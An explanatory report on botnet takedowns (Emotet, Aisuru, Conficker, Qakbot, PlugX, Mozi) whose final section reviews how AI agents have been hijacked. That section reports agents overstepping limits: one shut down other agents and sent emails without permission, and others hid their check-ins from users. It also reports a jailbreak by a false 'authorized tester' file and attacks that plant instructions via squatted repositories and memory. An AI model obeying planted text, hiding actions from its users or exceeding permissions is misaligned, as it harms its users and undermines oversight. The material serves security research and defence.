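In 2017 Emotet disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost the district more than $1.4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. The department put the total damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Ukrainian police estimated $2.5 billion, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*.

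### Relays and main servers

Emotet had several hundred servers around the world. Some managed the bots, some infected new computers and some served other criminal groups. Vumetric's *International Action Targets Emotet Crimeware* (2021) describes the control servers as arranged in several tiers. Dutch police said there were three main servers behind the relays in the outer tier, two of them in the Netherlands.

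The operators also divided the bots into three groups, which researchers called epochs. Each epoch had its own relays and encryption keys, so losing one epoch's relays did not affect the other two.

Suppose a bot has the addresses of 50 relays and the police switch off 40 of them. The bot tries one address after another until a relay answers, and the operators can then send it an updated program with 50 new addresses. But if the police control the server that supplies the updates, they don't have to find every relay, because the remaining relays will deliver whatever program the police put on that server.

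The bots contacted their servers through numerical internet addresses, not domain names, so registries could not redirect them as they had with Gameover Zeus. The police had to seize the servers or get help from the companies that hosted them. As in Operation Tovar, they also had to act in several countries at the same time.

### Finding the servers

Linda Bertram, a prosecutor in Frankfurt's cybercrime unit, describes the German investigation in a lecture (*Gefangen im Netz?*, 2022). She says Germany's federal police, the BKA, received a tip about a server in Brazil from which infected computers downloaded malware. Anyone could read the server's log files, which led investigators to a server in Germany.

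Investigators monitored the German server but found no useful leads. The BKA's analysis of the malware produced better ones, and investigators then intercepted the traffic of many other servers. Britain's National Crime Agency spent nearly two years mapping the network with its foreign partners, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet*.

The servers that spread the malware were easier to find but less useful to seize. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they were typically web servers that the gang had hacked without their owners' knowledge. The FBI notified more than 20 American hosting companies and passed information about hundreds of other addresses to authorities in more than 50 countries.

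### The operation of 26 January 2021

Authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took part in the operation. Europol and Eurojust, the European Union's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, coordinated it. Bertram reports that police seized servers in all eight countries. The Dutch police could also hack into servers under a recent law. The German prosecutors had to word their requests for help to fit each country's law.

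What happened to the people behind Emotet is less clear. OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) reports that Ukrainian police released a video of a raid and announced that they had identified two citizens who took part in the scheme. Some press reports mentioned two arrests. But Bertram, speaking 18 months later, lists only searches at the homes or premises of one suspect and two witnesses, followed by questioning, and mentions no trial.

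The infection counts are also hard to compare. Investigators found addresses on the servers for about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021, including more than 45,000 in the United States. Bertram says that over 50,000 systems were redirected to the police's servers. The 1.6 million figure covers nine and a half months and must include many computers that somebody had already cleaned, while Bertram's may cover only part of the operation. Neither figure is the number of computers that received the police's program.

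### How the uninstaller worked

Emotet's bots regularly downloaded new versions of the malware. Police in the countries where the update servers were located replaced the criminals' file with their own, and the bots downloaded and ran it as a routine update. The new program contacted only police servers, so the operators could no longer reach the infected computers. It was set to expire on 25 April 2021.

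On that date, the program stopped all of Emotet's processes and removed the entry that launched them when Windows started, as BornCity's *Details of Emotet uninstallation by law enforcement officials* explains. The criminals' original file stayed on the computer in quarantine, where it could not run.

Signature checks prevented such an update through the peer networks of Gameover Zeus and Sality, but Emotet's bots evidently accepted the police file from the server. If Emotet's operators had required a signature and kept the private key on a computer elsewhere, the police could still have cut the bots off but probably could not have updated them.

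BornCity's *Emotet reportedly uninstalls itself on April 25, 2021* notes that it was unclear why the police waited so long to remove the malware. One likely reason is that the owners needed to know about the infection. While the bots were reporting to the police, the BKA could pass their addresses to national response teams, which worked with internet providers to warn the owners. The police file left TrickBot and any other malware in place, and without a warning, an owner who stopped seeing signs of Emotet might never have looked for the rest.

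On 16 April, the BKA published a search pattern that administrators could use to find Emotet's files. Antivirus programs may have blocked the police program on some computers. BornCity found that every scanner on VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, classified it as a Trojan.

### The legal dispute in Germany

The police had changed software on victims' computers without asking the owners. Bertram describes the main legal basis in Germany as a "Hybrid-Beschluss", a court order that combined the seizure of servers with the use of technical means. The order also covered systems that investigators discovered later, which was useful because Emotet's addresses kept changing.

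The prosecutors also relied on an ancillary power that German lawyers call an "Annexkompetenz". If the law allows the police to do something, this power allows the steps they need to do it properly. The police could seize Emotet's infrastructure as evidence, but the operators might have taken it back unless the police also cut them off from the bots. Bertram accordingly describes the servers to which the bots were redirected as a system for securing evidence. Quarantining the criminals' file instead of deleting it also fits this reasoning.

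The U.S. Justice Department stressed that the operation affected only what Emotet's operators had installed on the computers, not the owners' own information.

Critics in Germany welcomed the takedown but argued that the BKA had probably exceeded its powers, and called for a legal review. BornCity asked whether distributing the update might count as computer sabotage, since German law restricts changes to other people's systems. The need to gather evidence is weakest as a justification for the uninstaller. Redirecting a bot shows the police which computer is infected, but stopping the malware three months later mainly protects the computer's owner. Under German law, preventing harm is a separate police task from investigating crimes and requires separate powers.

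A bill that reached the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, in 2026 would give the BKA "clear powers" to prevent harm from cyberattacks. These include redirecting or blocking traffic and reading, deleting or changing data on computer systems. The bill supports the critics' view that the rules in 2021 did not clearly cover this kind of operation, though it doesn't prove that the BKA acted unlawfully.

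### Emotet's return

On 14 November 2021, less than seven months after the uninstall date, computers infected with TrickBot began to download a new version of Emotet. The downloads helped Emotet's operators start again. Some of these computers may have belonged to the old Emotet botnet, since Emotet had installed TrickBot on victims' computers for years and the police had not removed TrickBot.

The new bots formed two groups with new encryption keys, and Emotet was soon sending spam again. Lumen counted about 130,000 infected machines between November 2021 and March 2022. That is well below the 1.6 million found on the old servers, though the earlier count covered a period more than twice as long.

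Emotet stopped sending spam in the summer of 2022, resumed briefly that November and ran another campaign in March 2023. By then Microsoft had started blocking macros in Office documents downloaded from the internet, which made Emotet's usual method less effective. The botnet went quiet again after the spring of 2023. This is only weak evidence that the operators have given up, because Emotet had already come back from several long breaks.

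The police took the old bots from the operators, but whoever still had the malware's code and a partner with infected computers could still rebuild the botnet. The operation therefore interrupted Emotet for only about ten months, though it seems to have left the botnet much smaller.

### Four botnets lose their servers in March 2026

On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure used by the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. Canadian and German police acted against suspected operators at the same time. Together the four botnets had infected more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, webcams and routers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The operators rented out the botnets for denial-of-service attacks,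 some of which reached about 30 terabits per second.

KrebsOnSecurity reports that Aisuru's operators used it to start Kimwolf in October 2025. Kimwolf mainly infected Android TV boxes, which it reached through residential proxy services. These services let customers send traffic through other people's home connections. From inside a home network, the attackers could find TV boxes that accepted commands without a password.

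The Justice Department said the operation was meant to disrupt communications, prevent new infections and limit future attacks, but did not mention an uninstaller. Unlike the Emotet bots that received the police file, these devices could become active again as soon as their operators found a way to contact them.

### Aisuru after the seizure

The security company Bitsight had been recording the attack commands sent to Aisuru's bots since February. Its *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* (2026) reports about 1,559 commands a day in the three weeks before the seizure, then none for about three weeks starting on 19 March.

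Some attacks may have continued unseen, because Bitsight had also lost contact with Aisuru's servers. It regained access on 15 April through a new version of the malware, which used a different domain to find the servers. From then on, Bitsight recorded an average of 521 commands a day, a third of the earlier rate, with several interruptions of more than a day.

The operators had tried to recover sooner. Aisuru's bots found their command servers by reading encoded addresses from a domain's public records. The domain in use ended in .su, which is run from Russia, whereas the American warrants covered domains registered in the United States. Bitsight could still read addresses there until about 27 March, eight days after the seizure. In the week of 24 March, 123 new server addresses appeared.

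After this burst, the operators ran roughly one active server a week. Bitsight doesn't know exactly why the botnet stayed so much smaller. Replacement servers may have been hard to keep online, since FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets after large-scale C2* reports that Lumen had blocked traffic to more than 550 Aisuru and Kimwolf servers in four months. The police action against suspected operators may also have contributed.

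Attack counts do not fully measure Aisuru's recovery, because the operators could make money from the devices in other ways. In late June, they used the bots to look for Android devices with an open debugging connection and installed a program that turned them into proxies for rent. By the time Bitsight published its findings, it no longer saw attack commands, but Aisuru still had five working command servers.

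Like Glassworm, the new proxy program gets its servers' addresses from a blockchain. It looks them up in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory stored on Ethereum, and tries ordinary web domains if that fails.

### Kimwolf and the other two botnets

Kimwolf had adopted the same method before the March operation. On 3 February, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a version that looked up command servers through Ethereum and had a backup address on Tor, a network that hides a server's location. Defenders had taken down Kimwolf's domains twice in December 2025, and Unit 42 says the developers added the backup in response.

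Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man from Ottawa on 20 May on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. He faces charges in Canada and the United States. Yet Bitsight saw Kimwolf scanning local networks from at least 5 June, and on 7 July its bots used the same relay server as Aisuru's bots and received the same proxy program. Presumably somebody else could still control the botnet after his arrest.

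Bitsight's measurements don't cover JackSkid or Mossad, so we can't tell from them whether those botnets recovered. Even if they didn't, other criminals could infect the same devices. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* reports that, around the time of the seizure, researchers at Nokia were already watching a new botnet compete for vulnerable devices and remove rival malware from them. Aisuru itself had grown quickly after another botnet, RapperBot, was disrupted in August 2025.

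## Cleaning infected machines, and how long takedowns last

Defenders can isolate the bots of a peer-to-peer network just by joining it, as they did with Sality. To remove the malware remotely, they need either access to the infected computers or the ability to give the bots orders. The cases so far fit this rule. Controlling a server isn't always enough to give orders, however. Emotet's bots accepted the police's uninstaller, but bots running the later version of Gameover Zeus would not have taken orders from the researchers who held one of their domains.

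Conficker, a much larger example, began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Its bots looked for orders on 250 new web domains a day. From early 2009, a working group of companies, registries and researchers took over or blocked those domains. But the bots installed only programs that the operators had signed, so the group could count the infected computers but had to leave the cleaning to their owners.

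### Warning the owners

Only the internet provider can tell which customer was using an address that a sinkhole has recorded. The Shadowserver Foundation therefore sends network operators a daily list of the addresses of infected machines in their networks. The addresses come from sinkholes and honeypots, which are decoy machines that wait for malware to attack them. Senki's *PlugX Infections* describes how Shadowserver also passes on data from other organizations' sinkholes.

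In some countries, a national centre coordinates this work. Germany's centre opened in 2010. It identified infected computers, had providers warn the customers, and offered free removal tools, an online forum and a call centre. In Finland, the national response team, the telecoms regulator and the main providers have run a similar scheme since 2005.

### Six years of Conficker

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measures how quickly people removed the Conficker worm, using records from February 2009 to September 2014 from the sinkhole that received the botnet's traffic. Conficker's operators had abandoned the botnet early on, so unlike the operators of Kelihos, they were not replacing the bots they lost.

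Counting a week's addresses would have made Germany look much worse than the Netherlands, because a German home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months. For each of 62 countries, the researchers instead divided the average number of addresses per hour by the number of broadband subscribers. An hourly count misses computers that are switched off, but this hardly matters for measuring how fast the number of infected computers falls.

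Cutting Conficker off from its operators did not stop it from spreading. It could copy itself to unpatched computers, USB drives and shared folders without any orders, and the number of infected machines typically peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the working group began blocking domains. After the peak, the number fell by a roughly constant percentage each week:

bots(t) = H × e<sup>−γt</sup>

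H is the number of bots at the peak, t is the number of weeks since then, and γ is the weekly rate of decline. In the median country γ was 0.009, so e<sup>−0.468</sup>, or 63 per cent, of the bots were left after 52 weeks, a decline of 37 per cent a year. At that rate the number halves about every year and a half. The decline was 23 per cent a year in the slowest countries and more than 50 per cent in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of the study.

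Conficker did not disappear noticeably faster in the seven countries with national centres: Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Finland. If the centres had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one measured would still occur by chance about half the time (p = 0.54). With only seven such countries, the comparison could have missed a modest effect. The German centre's staff also told the researchers that much of the country's response to Conficker took place before the centre opened.

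Providers had little reason to spend money on a botnet without an operator. Participants in the German and Dutch schemes said that providers received the Conficker data but may not have acted on it. Asghari and colleagues consider it a mistake to neglect these infections, because a computer with Conficker is open to other malware too. Over six weeks in late 2014, 15 per cent of the IP addresses in a Gameover Zeus sinkhole also appeared in the Conficker sinkhole. Shared and changing addresses may have inflated that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gives 6 per cent.

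Two North American providers that warned their customers said that some repeatedly ignored the notices and others were soon reinfected. Conficker disabled Windows updates and common antivirus programs, which might otherwise have removed it without the owner's help. In many countries the botnet shrank more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, which suggests that people with infected computers were slower than average to replace them.

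### Quarantine for Mirai

A warning is harder to ignore if customers lose their internet connection until they have read it. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* with a European provider that had several million customers. They studied customers whose devices were infected with Mirai, malware that infects cameras, video recorders, storage drives and routers.

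Every day, the provider compared Shadowserver's list with its customer records and put infected customers in a "walled garden", where they could open only 41 approved sites, including banks, webmail services and antivirus companies. If they tried to visit any other site, they saw a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. Customers could restore their own connection by filling in a form about what they had done. They lost this option after two quarantines within 30 days.

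From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to three groups. They counted a customer as clean after 14 days only if they saw no sign of Mirai in the next 21 days either.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No warning for 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

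The emails had no measurable effect. The researchers later interviewed 16 of the recipients, and only half remembered getting an email. Quarantine worked better than no warning by 18 percentage points, but the groups were small, and that difference amounts to about seven customers.

Surprisingly, 74 per cent of the customers who got no warning were clean after two weeks. One reason is that Mirai usually stops running when someone restarts the device. But a restart doesn't fix the weakness that let Mirai in. The researchers infected seven vulnerable devices in a laboratory, restarted them and put them back online. Six had malware again within an hour, and the router had it again in less than two minutes.

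Real customers did much better than these devices. Of 97 customers the provider quarantined before the trial, only five showed signs of Mirai again during the following five months. Around 40 per cent of quarantined customers told the provider they had disconnected a device, which would explain some of the low reinfection rate. It can't explain why most customers who received no warning also stayed clean for at least three weeks, and Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation.

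Many customers cleaned their devices without understanding the problem. About a third of those quarantined said they had run an antivirus program on their PC, which does not clean an infected camera.

A provider can quarantine only the customers it knows are infected, and Shadowserver's list was far from complete. The researchers also watched a large block of unused internet addresses, which receive traffic when Mirai scans for new victims. On a typical day they saw about 150 infected addresses in the provider's network, roughly ten times as many as Shadowserver reported. Quarantine is also expensive for the provider. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, and some complained that they couldn't work. Since the provider pays for quarantine and other people get most of the benefit, the researchers doubt that many providers will do it.

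The 92 per cent figure would probably not hold for Conficker or Sality, which are still there after a restart.

### Qakbot's uninstaller

Authorities can remove malware remotely even if the machine's owner never reads a warning. Qakbot infected Windows computers through spam and gave ransomware gangs a way into them. After gaining access to the botnet's infrastructure, the FBI redirected its traffic through FBI servers in August 2023 and commanded the bots to download an uninstaller, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Authorities in France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Romania and Latvia also took part.

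The department's announcement reports more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. Like the 1.6 million for Emotet, this is the number identified from the botnet's infrastructure, not the number cleaned. Krebs on Security (2023) reports that the authorities removed the malware from "tens of thousands" of computers.

The uninstaller only disconnected a computer from Qakbot. Any other malware a ransomware gang had already installed stayed on the machine, as TrickBot did after the Emotet operation. The FBI therefore needed Shadowserver, Microsoft and others to help warn the victims.

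### PlugX and a seven-dollar server

PlugX is a spying program that many groups linked to China have used. The US government attributes one version, which spread through USB drives, to Mustang Panda, a group of hackers that it says China paid to develop the malware. All copies of this version contacted a single internet address. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia bought that address for $7, as The Hacker News (2024) reports, which gave it the power to send orders to the copies.

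*Unplugging PlugX*, by the Sekoia researchers Aimé and Meslay (2024), explains why the bots would obey a new owner. PlugX encrypted its traffic with a two-part key. Every copy of the malware contained the first part, which researchers could read, and the server supplied the second. The bots did not check commands for a signature, so they would accept them from anyone who controlled the server's address. This also made it risky to leave the bots alone. The botnet looked dead, but Aimé and Meslay point out that anyone who later got the address, or could intercept traffic to it, could have commanded the infected machines.

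Between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses contacted the sinkhole each day. The six-month total was much higher, at 2.5 million according to The Record, mostly because many computers' addresses changed during that time.

Sekoia found two ways to remove PlugX. The simpler one was to send a self-delete command that the malware's makers had built in. The other was to send the infected computer a new program, which could also clean any USB drive connected at the time and restore the user's hidden files. This would have been more thorough, but it meant running new code on strangers' computers and changing the contents of their drives. SecurityWeek noted that even this program might not completely remove the worm, since it would not stay on the computer to clean drives connected later.

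Sekoia left it to national authorities to decide whether to send either. The Paris prosecutor's office began the removals on 18 July 2024, with support from Europol. Sekoia built a website where each country's authorities could choose which networks to clean. When an infected computer in one of those networks contacted the sinkhole, the sinkhole replied with the removal command.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 were interested in removing the malware, and ten did so, mainly with the self-delete command. The sinkhole sent 59,475 payloads to 5,539 addresses, almost eleven per address, perhaps because some offices had many infected computers or because USB drives kept reinfecting the same computers. The number of addresses was low because the ten countries were not the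 most heavily infected and some cleaned only selected networks.

The FBI used the same method in the United States. It tested the commands, then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024. The last expired on 3 January 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. Courthouse News reports that the command deleted the files PlugX had created, stopped PlugX and then deleted it.

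At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, according to Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025). One computer could have had many addresses over those 16 months, so the FBI did not necessarily miss nine computers out of ten. The FBI does not appear to have published an estimate of how many it missed.

Sekoia could not send commands to infected computers that had no internet connection, and an unplugged USB drive could still carry the worm. The cleanup also didn't keep other attackers from using PlugX. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, lists reports of new PlugX attacks as late as May 2026.

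### Who switched off Mozi

Emotet, Qakbot and PlugX all had servers that defenders could take over. Mozi was a peer-to-peer botnet of routers and video recorders, and its bots accepted only signed commands. Yet in August 2023 it almost disappeared, first in India and about a week later in China. The security company ESET then found the cause, a program that stopped Mozi, replaced its file and disabled some of the device's network services.

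The program had a valid signature, so whoever sent it must have had the private key or the help of someone who did. ESET suggested that Mozi's makers may have shut it down themselves, or that the Chinese police may have forced them to. Nobody has publicly taken responsibility, so the sender's authority, if any, is unknown.

Mozi fits the rule about giving orders. Its peer-to-peer layout didn't prevent removal and may have helped the removal program reach bots behind home routers. If police arrested the operator of a similar botnet and found his private key, they could remove it the same way.

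### Acting on strangers' computers

American authorities rely on search warrants for these removals. Under Rule 41 of the federal rules of criminal procedure, a judge can usually authorize searches only within one district. Since December 2016, the rule has allowed a judge to issue a single warrant for remote searches of hacked computers in five or more districts. The rule allows investigators to search computers and to seize or copy data. It does not mention deletion, so removing malware has to count as a form of seizure.

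The authorities did not ask the owners for permission. The Stack's *PlugX* points out that users did not know the FBI was accessing their computers remotely. The FBI told them through their internet providers, and, according to The Record, the Justice Department kept the operation secret from August until January. Asking first would have been slow and missed many people, judging by how few customers remembered the emails about Mirai. But the owners could not refuse or make a backup first.

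The FBI said its tests showed that the PlugX commands did not affect the computers' normal functions or collect their contents. Tests reduce the risk of damage, but nobody can test every combination of software victims might have. Removal can also destroy evidence. Once PlugX and its files are gone, it is harder for a company to find out what the spies took. The police who dealt with Emotet avoided part of this problem by leaving the criminals' file in quarantine.

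Cleaning computers abroad raises a separate problem, because an American judge has no authority over them. The French PlugX operation left the decision to each country, and as a result most of the 34 countries that asked for data never removed anything. With Qakbot, the FBI's servers sent the uninstaller to computers "in the United States and elsewhere". The U.S. Department of Justice named six partner countries, but Qakbot had victims around the world. The FBI's approach probably cleaned more machines than leaving the decision to each country would have, but it meant acting in countries that may not have agreed to it.

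The case for removal is strongest when the command affects only the malware and the computer would otherwise stay open to whoever next gets control of the server. The self-delete command for PlugX met both conditions. The case is much weaker for the program that ended Mozi, because it also shut off services on the devices. An owner who used one of those services to manage a router would have lost access without knowing why.

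### How long takedowns last

How long a takedown lasts depends on what you measure. Defenders usually report how many bots have lost contact with their operator, because their sinkholes record this. By that measure, the Conficker operation has been a lasting success, apart from two errors in March 2009 that let the operators update part of the botnet. But that measure doesn't show how many computers are still infected, and that number kept growing for almost two years.

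A takedown can reduce the harm a botnet does without disconnecting its bots. In December 2013, Microsoft, the FBI and Europol acted against the servers that ZeroAccess used for advertising fraud, but left its peer-to-peer network alone. The operators could still reach their bots and sent them new instructions within a day. Then they stopped, and their last update contained the words "WHITE FLAG". Dell SecureWorks saw the fraud start again in March 2014, about three months after the operation.

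Qakbot's operators, by contrast, allegedly kept harming some of the same kinds of victims after they lost their botnet. In May 2025, American prosecutors charged a Russian man, Rustam Gallyamov, as the leader of the group. They alleged that he and his partners found other ways into companies' networks and continued to help ransomware gangs. One alleged method was to flood employees with unwanted email, then pose as technical support and offer to fix the problem.

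How long a botnet takes to return depends on what counts as a return. The new Gameover Zeus may have had different operators, and the revived Emotet seems to have been much smaller than the original. Aisuru had new servers within days of the March 2026 seizure, but months later its attacks were still well below their earlier rate.

Few operations have figures for all three measures. The number of disconnected bots usually comes from the organization that carried out the takedown, which also chooses when to publish it. Attack commands are a better guide to harm, but researchers can count them only while they have access to the botnet. Fraud and ransomware are even harder to attribute, because the gangs that rented one botnet can rent another.

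## How hijacked AI agents have been controlled so far

The term "agent botnet" can refer to two kinds of network. In the first, an attacker uses planted text to trick an AI agent into installing ordinary malware. The user's computer becomes the bot and stays one even if the user deletes the agent. In the second, the agent itself is the bot. It follows orders written in its memory or in something it reads, and the computer may contain no malware.

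In October 2024, researchers demonstrated two kinds of hijacking under almost the same name. In "ZombAIs", a web page got an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to run malware that connected to a command server. In "ChatGPT ZombAI", a web page got ChatGPT to store in its memory an instruction to keep collecting new orders from GitHub. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists both attacks, but its table classifies only the second as lasting control of the agent itself.

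### Names that models invent

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen et al., 2026) studies how an attacker could create the first kind on a large scale. The attack relies on a common mistake, in which a coding agent guesses the wrong owner for a GitHub project. A project's address combines its owner's name with its own, but people usually remember only the project's name. If a user asks an agent to download a project and the model doesn't know the owner, it may guess. An attacker who can predict the guess registers that owner name first and publishes a project under it that contains instructions for agents. The attacker doesn't have to send anything to the victims or know who they are.

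To see how predictable the guesses are, the researchers asked six models for the download command for 15 projects, 100 times each. The models got the owner wrong in 92.4 per cent of the answers about ten projects from 2025, but in 0.9 per cent of those about five well-known older ones. The older projects were probably in the models' training data. In 27 per cent of the answers about recent projects, the model gave an owner name that nobody had registered. The models often gave the project's name as the owner's, so an attacker could guess the address without testing any model.

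Agents made far fewer mistakes when they searched the web first. In one set of tests, Cursor CLI, a coding agent, got 877 of 939 addresses right after searching, but only 4 of 442 without searching. Whether it searched depended on the model and on how the user worded the request. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, rarely searched. It tried to download from an unregistered owner in 26 per cent of 500 runs, with rates ranging from zero for three projects to 72 per cent for two others.

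The researchers also tested OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own computers, and two related programs. These assistants install add-ons, called skills, from a marketplace named ClawHub. When a user asked for the popular "skill vetter", OpenClaw dropped the first word and looked for "vetter", an unregistered name, in 38 of 40 trials across four models. In another test of 14 skills, 127 of 140 requests led to an unregistered name. The researchers had picked skills whose names were likely to cause this error, so the rate for an average skill is presumably lower.

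### From a wrong name to a running program

An agent that downloads the attacker's files still has to act on them. The researchers therefore measured both steps.

| Agents tested | Trials per test | Agent fetched the researchers' version | Whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six coding tools (eight tests) | 20 | 35–100% | 20–65% |
| OpenClaw and two related assistants (ten tests) | 10 | 80–100% | 40–100% |

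In some tests, success meant the agent ran the researchers' program. In others, it meant the agent misused its own tools, for instance by sending the researchers a summary of the user's conversation. The 40 per cent result came from OpenClaw with an OpenAI model, which read the add-on's scripts first and sometimes refused to run them.

These rates are rough. Four successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 6 to 44 per cent, and ten successes in ten trials with a rate as low as 69 per cent. All the coding tests used the same project.

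Spira and colleagues did not build a working botnet. According to the paper's ethics section, they published only harmless copies of the real projects and skills, then added the malicious instructions on their own test machine. According to the main text, however, the public GitHub project briefly contained the instructions too. The success rates therefore don't show whether GitHub or ClawHub would have caught a malicious version. ClawHub told the team that its automated reviews and scans block such releases. Spira and colleagues reply that other researchers have easily bypassed these scans, and cite a study that found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

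A criminal who used the method would control the resulting bots much like those in an older botnet. One of the test programs was a reverse shell, which connects the victim's computer to an address the attacker has chosen and then accepts commands. The attacker needs a machine at that address to act as the command server. The Hacker News' *New HalluSquatting Attack Could Trick AI Coding Assistants Into Installing Botnet Malware* (2026) calls the AI "the delivery van" and notes that it installs an ordinary bot.

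### Orders stored as text

When the agent itself is the bot, the attacker has to keep it obedient without installing a program. Brodt and colleagues call text designed to work like malware "promptware" and divide such attacks into seven stages:

1. The attacker gets his text into something the model reads.
2. The text overcomes the model's training to refuse harmful requests.
3. The model looks for files and tools that the attacker could use.
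4. The agent stores the instructions somewhere it will read them again.
5. The agent collects new orders from the attacker.
6. The instructions spread to other agents or programs.
7. The agent does the damage, such as sending out private data.

An attack can skip stages, but the fifth stage requires that the instructions survive the end of the session and that the agent read something on the internet that the attacker can change. ChatGPT ZombAI met both requirements. Its instructions were in ChatGPT's stored memories, which ChatGPT receives in every conversation, and its new orders were in GitHub issues, the public threads where people report bugs. GitHub served as a dead drop, much as Google Calendar later did for Glassworm.

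Attackers can control an assistant more reliably through instructions in its permanent memory than through a poisoned email. Instructions in memory affect every later conversation, while the assistant will act on the email only if it happens to retrieve it again.

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 attacks from February 2023 to January 2026, many of them demonstrations by researchers. In the abstract, they count at least 21 that went through four or more stages, but in the introduction they count 15. They mark only two as giving the attacker a channel for new orders: ChatGPT ZombAI and a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot in which control lasted one session.

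An attack can spread without such a channel. In March 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a piece of text that got email assistants to copy it into their outgoing messages, where other assistants would read it. It needed no command server because its instructions never changed, but the people who wrote them still controlled what it did.

### Agent Commander

In March 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a command server built for hijacked agents. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* describes how he took over three assistants by planting instructions in an email that OpenClaw received, a document that Kimi Claw analysed and a website that NanoClaw visited. The instructions told each agent to check in with his server regularly and ask for tasks.

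OpenClaw has a file of routine jobs that it rereads every 30 minutes by default, so the attack put Rehberger's instructions there. NanoClaw has no such file, so the attack added a scheduled task instead. The agents also hid their check-ins from their users.

Rehberger then gave the agents tasks in plain language. In one example, he asked OpenClaw to open the user's Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it to the server. The agent worked out the steps from his description, whereas the operator of an ordinary botnet would have had to write a program or send exact commands.

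This makes orders easier to write but less certain to work. Some of Rehberger's agents carried out only part of their instructions, and one eventually ignored them. Another found the planted text while summarizing its notes for the day. He reports that a newer Claude model detected more attacks, though he could still find ways around it.

Rehberger thinks attackers could lose precise control of their agents. He expects future hijacked agents to check in less often and pick up orders from dead drops. The post gives no success rates, and he had not released the tool, so other researchers could not easily check how long such control lasts.

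### A document its author could edit

An attacker may not need their own server to control a hijacked agent. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a person persuaded an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to save in its memory a link to a "constitution" on GitHub that the person could edit at any time. One version included a "security test day" on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down. Ash tried to do so, and also removed people from a chat server and sent emails without permission.

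Ash also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, and explained the document, although nobody had told it to share it. Bots in a peer-to-peer botnet pass on addresses similarly. Receiving a link does not make an agent obey the linked page, but if Jarvis had saved the link too, the same person could have directed both agents by editing one page. GitHub could have disrupted this by deleting the page, unless the agents had kept copies.

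### A criminal's own AI agent

AI agents can also help run botnets without being hijacked. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* analyses about 200 sessions in which a Russian-speaking criminal called bandcampro used Gemini CLI between 19 March and 21 April 2026. The botnet consisted of eight computers in a dental clinic, which ran an ordinary script that contacted a command server every five seconds. Gemini was working for its own user, the criminal.

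He still had to get around the model's refusals. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* reports that he claimed to be an authorized security tester and put this claim in a file that Gemini reread at the start of every session. Rehberger used a similar file to keep control of another person's agent.

On 23 March, firewalls and antivirus programs were blocking connections to bandcampro's old server. Gemini had already written a guide to the setup, and at 12:42 UTC bandcampro told it to study the guide and move the botnet. A new server was running by 12:48, after Gemini had fixed several errors without his help.

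But when he returned from a break at 14:20, Gemini found no bots online. It traced the problem to Cloudflare, a company that relays web traffic, which was splitting the bots' connections between the old server and the new one. He switched off the old server, and by 15:22 all the bots were back, two hours and 40 minutes after he had started.

TrendAI concludes that takedowns matter less if a criminal can rebuild so quickly. The case supports this only in part, because nobody had seized anything. Since Cloudflare was sending traffic to both servers, the bots were evidently still using an address that bandcampro controlled. If police had taken that address, he could still have set up another server in six minutes, but he would have had no way to direct the bots to it.

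Gemini produced 89 per cent of the text in the sessions, wrote all the code and made 59 suggestions the user hadn't asked for. Even so, the user decided what the botnet was for. When he asked for a program that would spread by itself through a network, Gemini refused and he moved on to something else.

### Borrowed models

A criminal can also use someone else's AI model without taking over an agent. Companies sometimes leave a model's server open to the internet by mistake, and anyone who finds it can send requests at the owner's expense. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent hijacking exposed AI backends to power offensive operations* reports that three operators used the lab's decoy servers this way between March and May 2026. Two ran automated hacking tools, and the third used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

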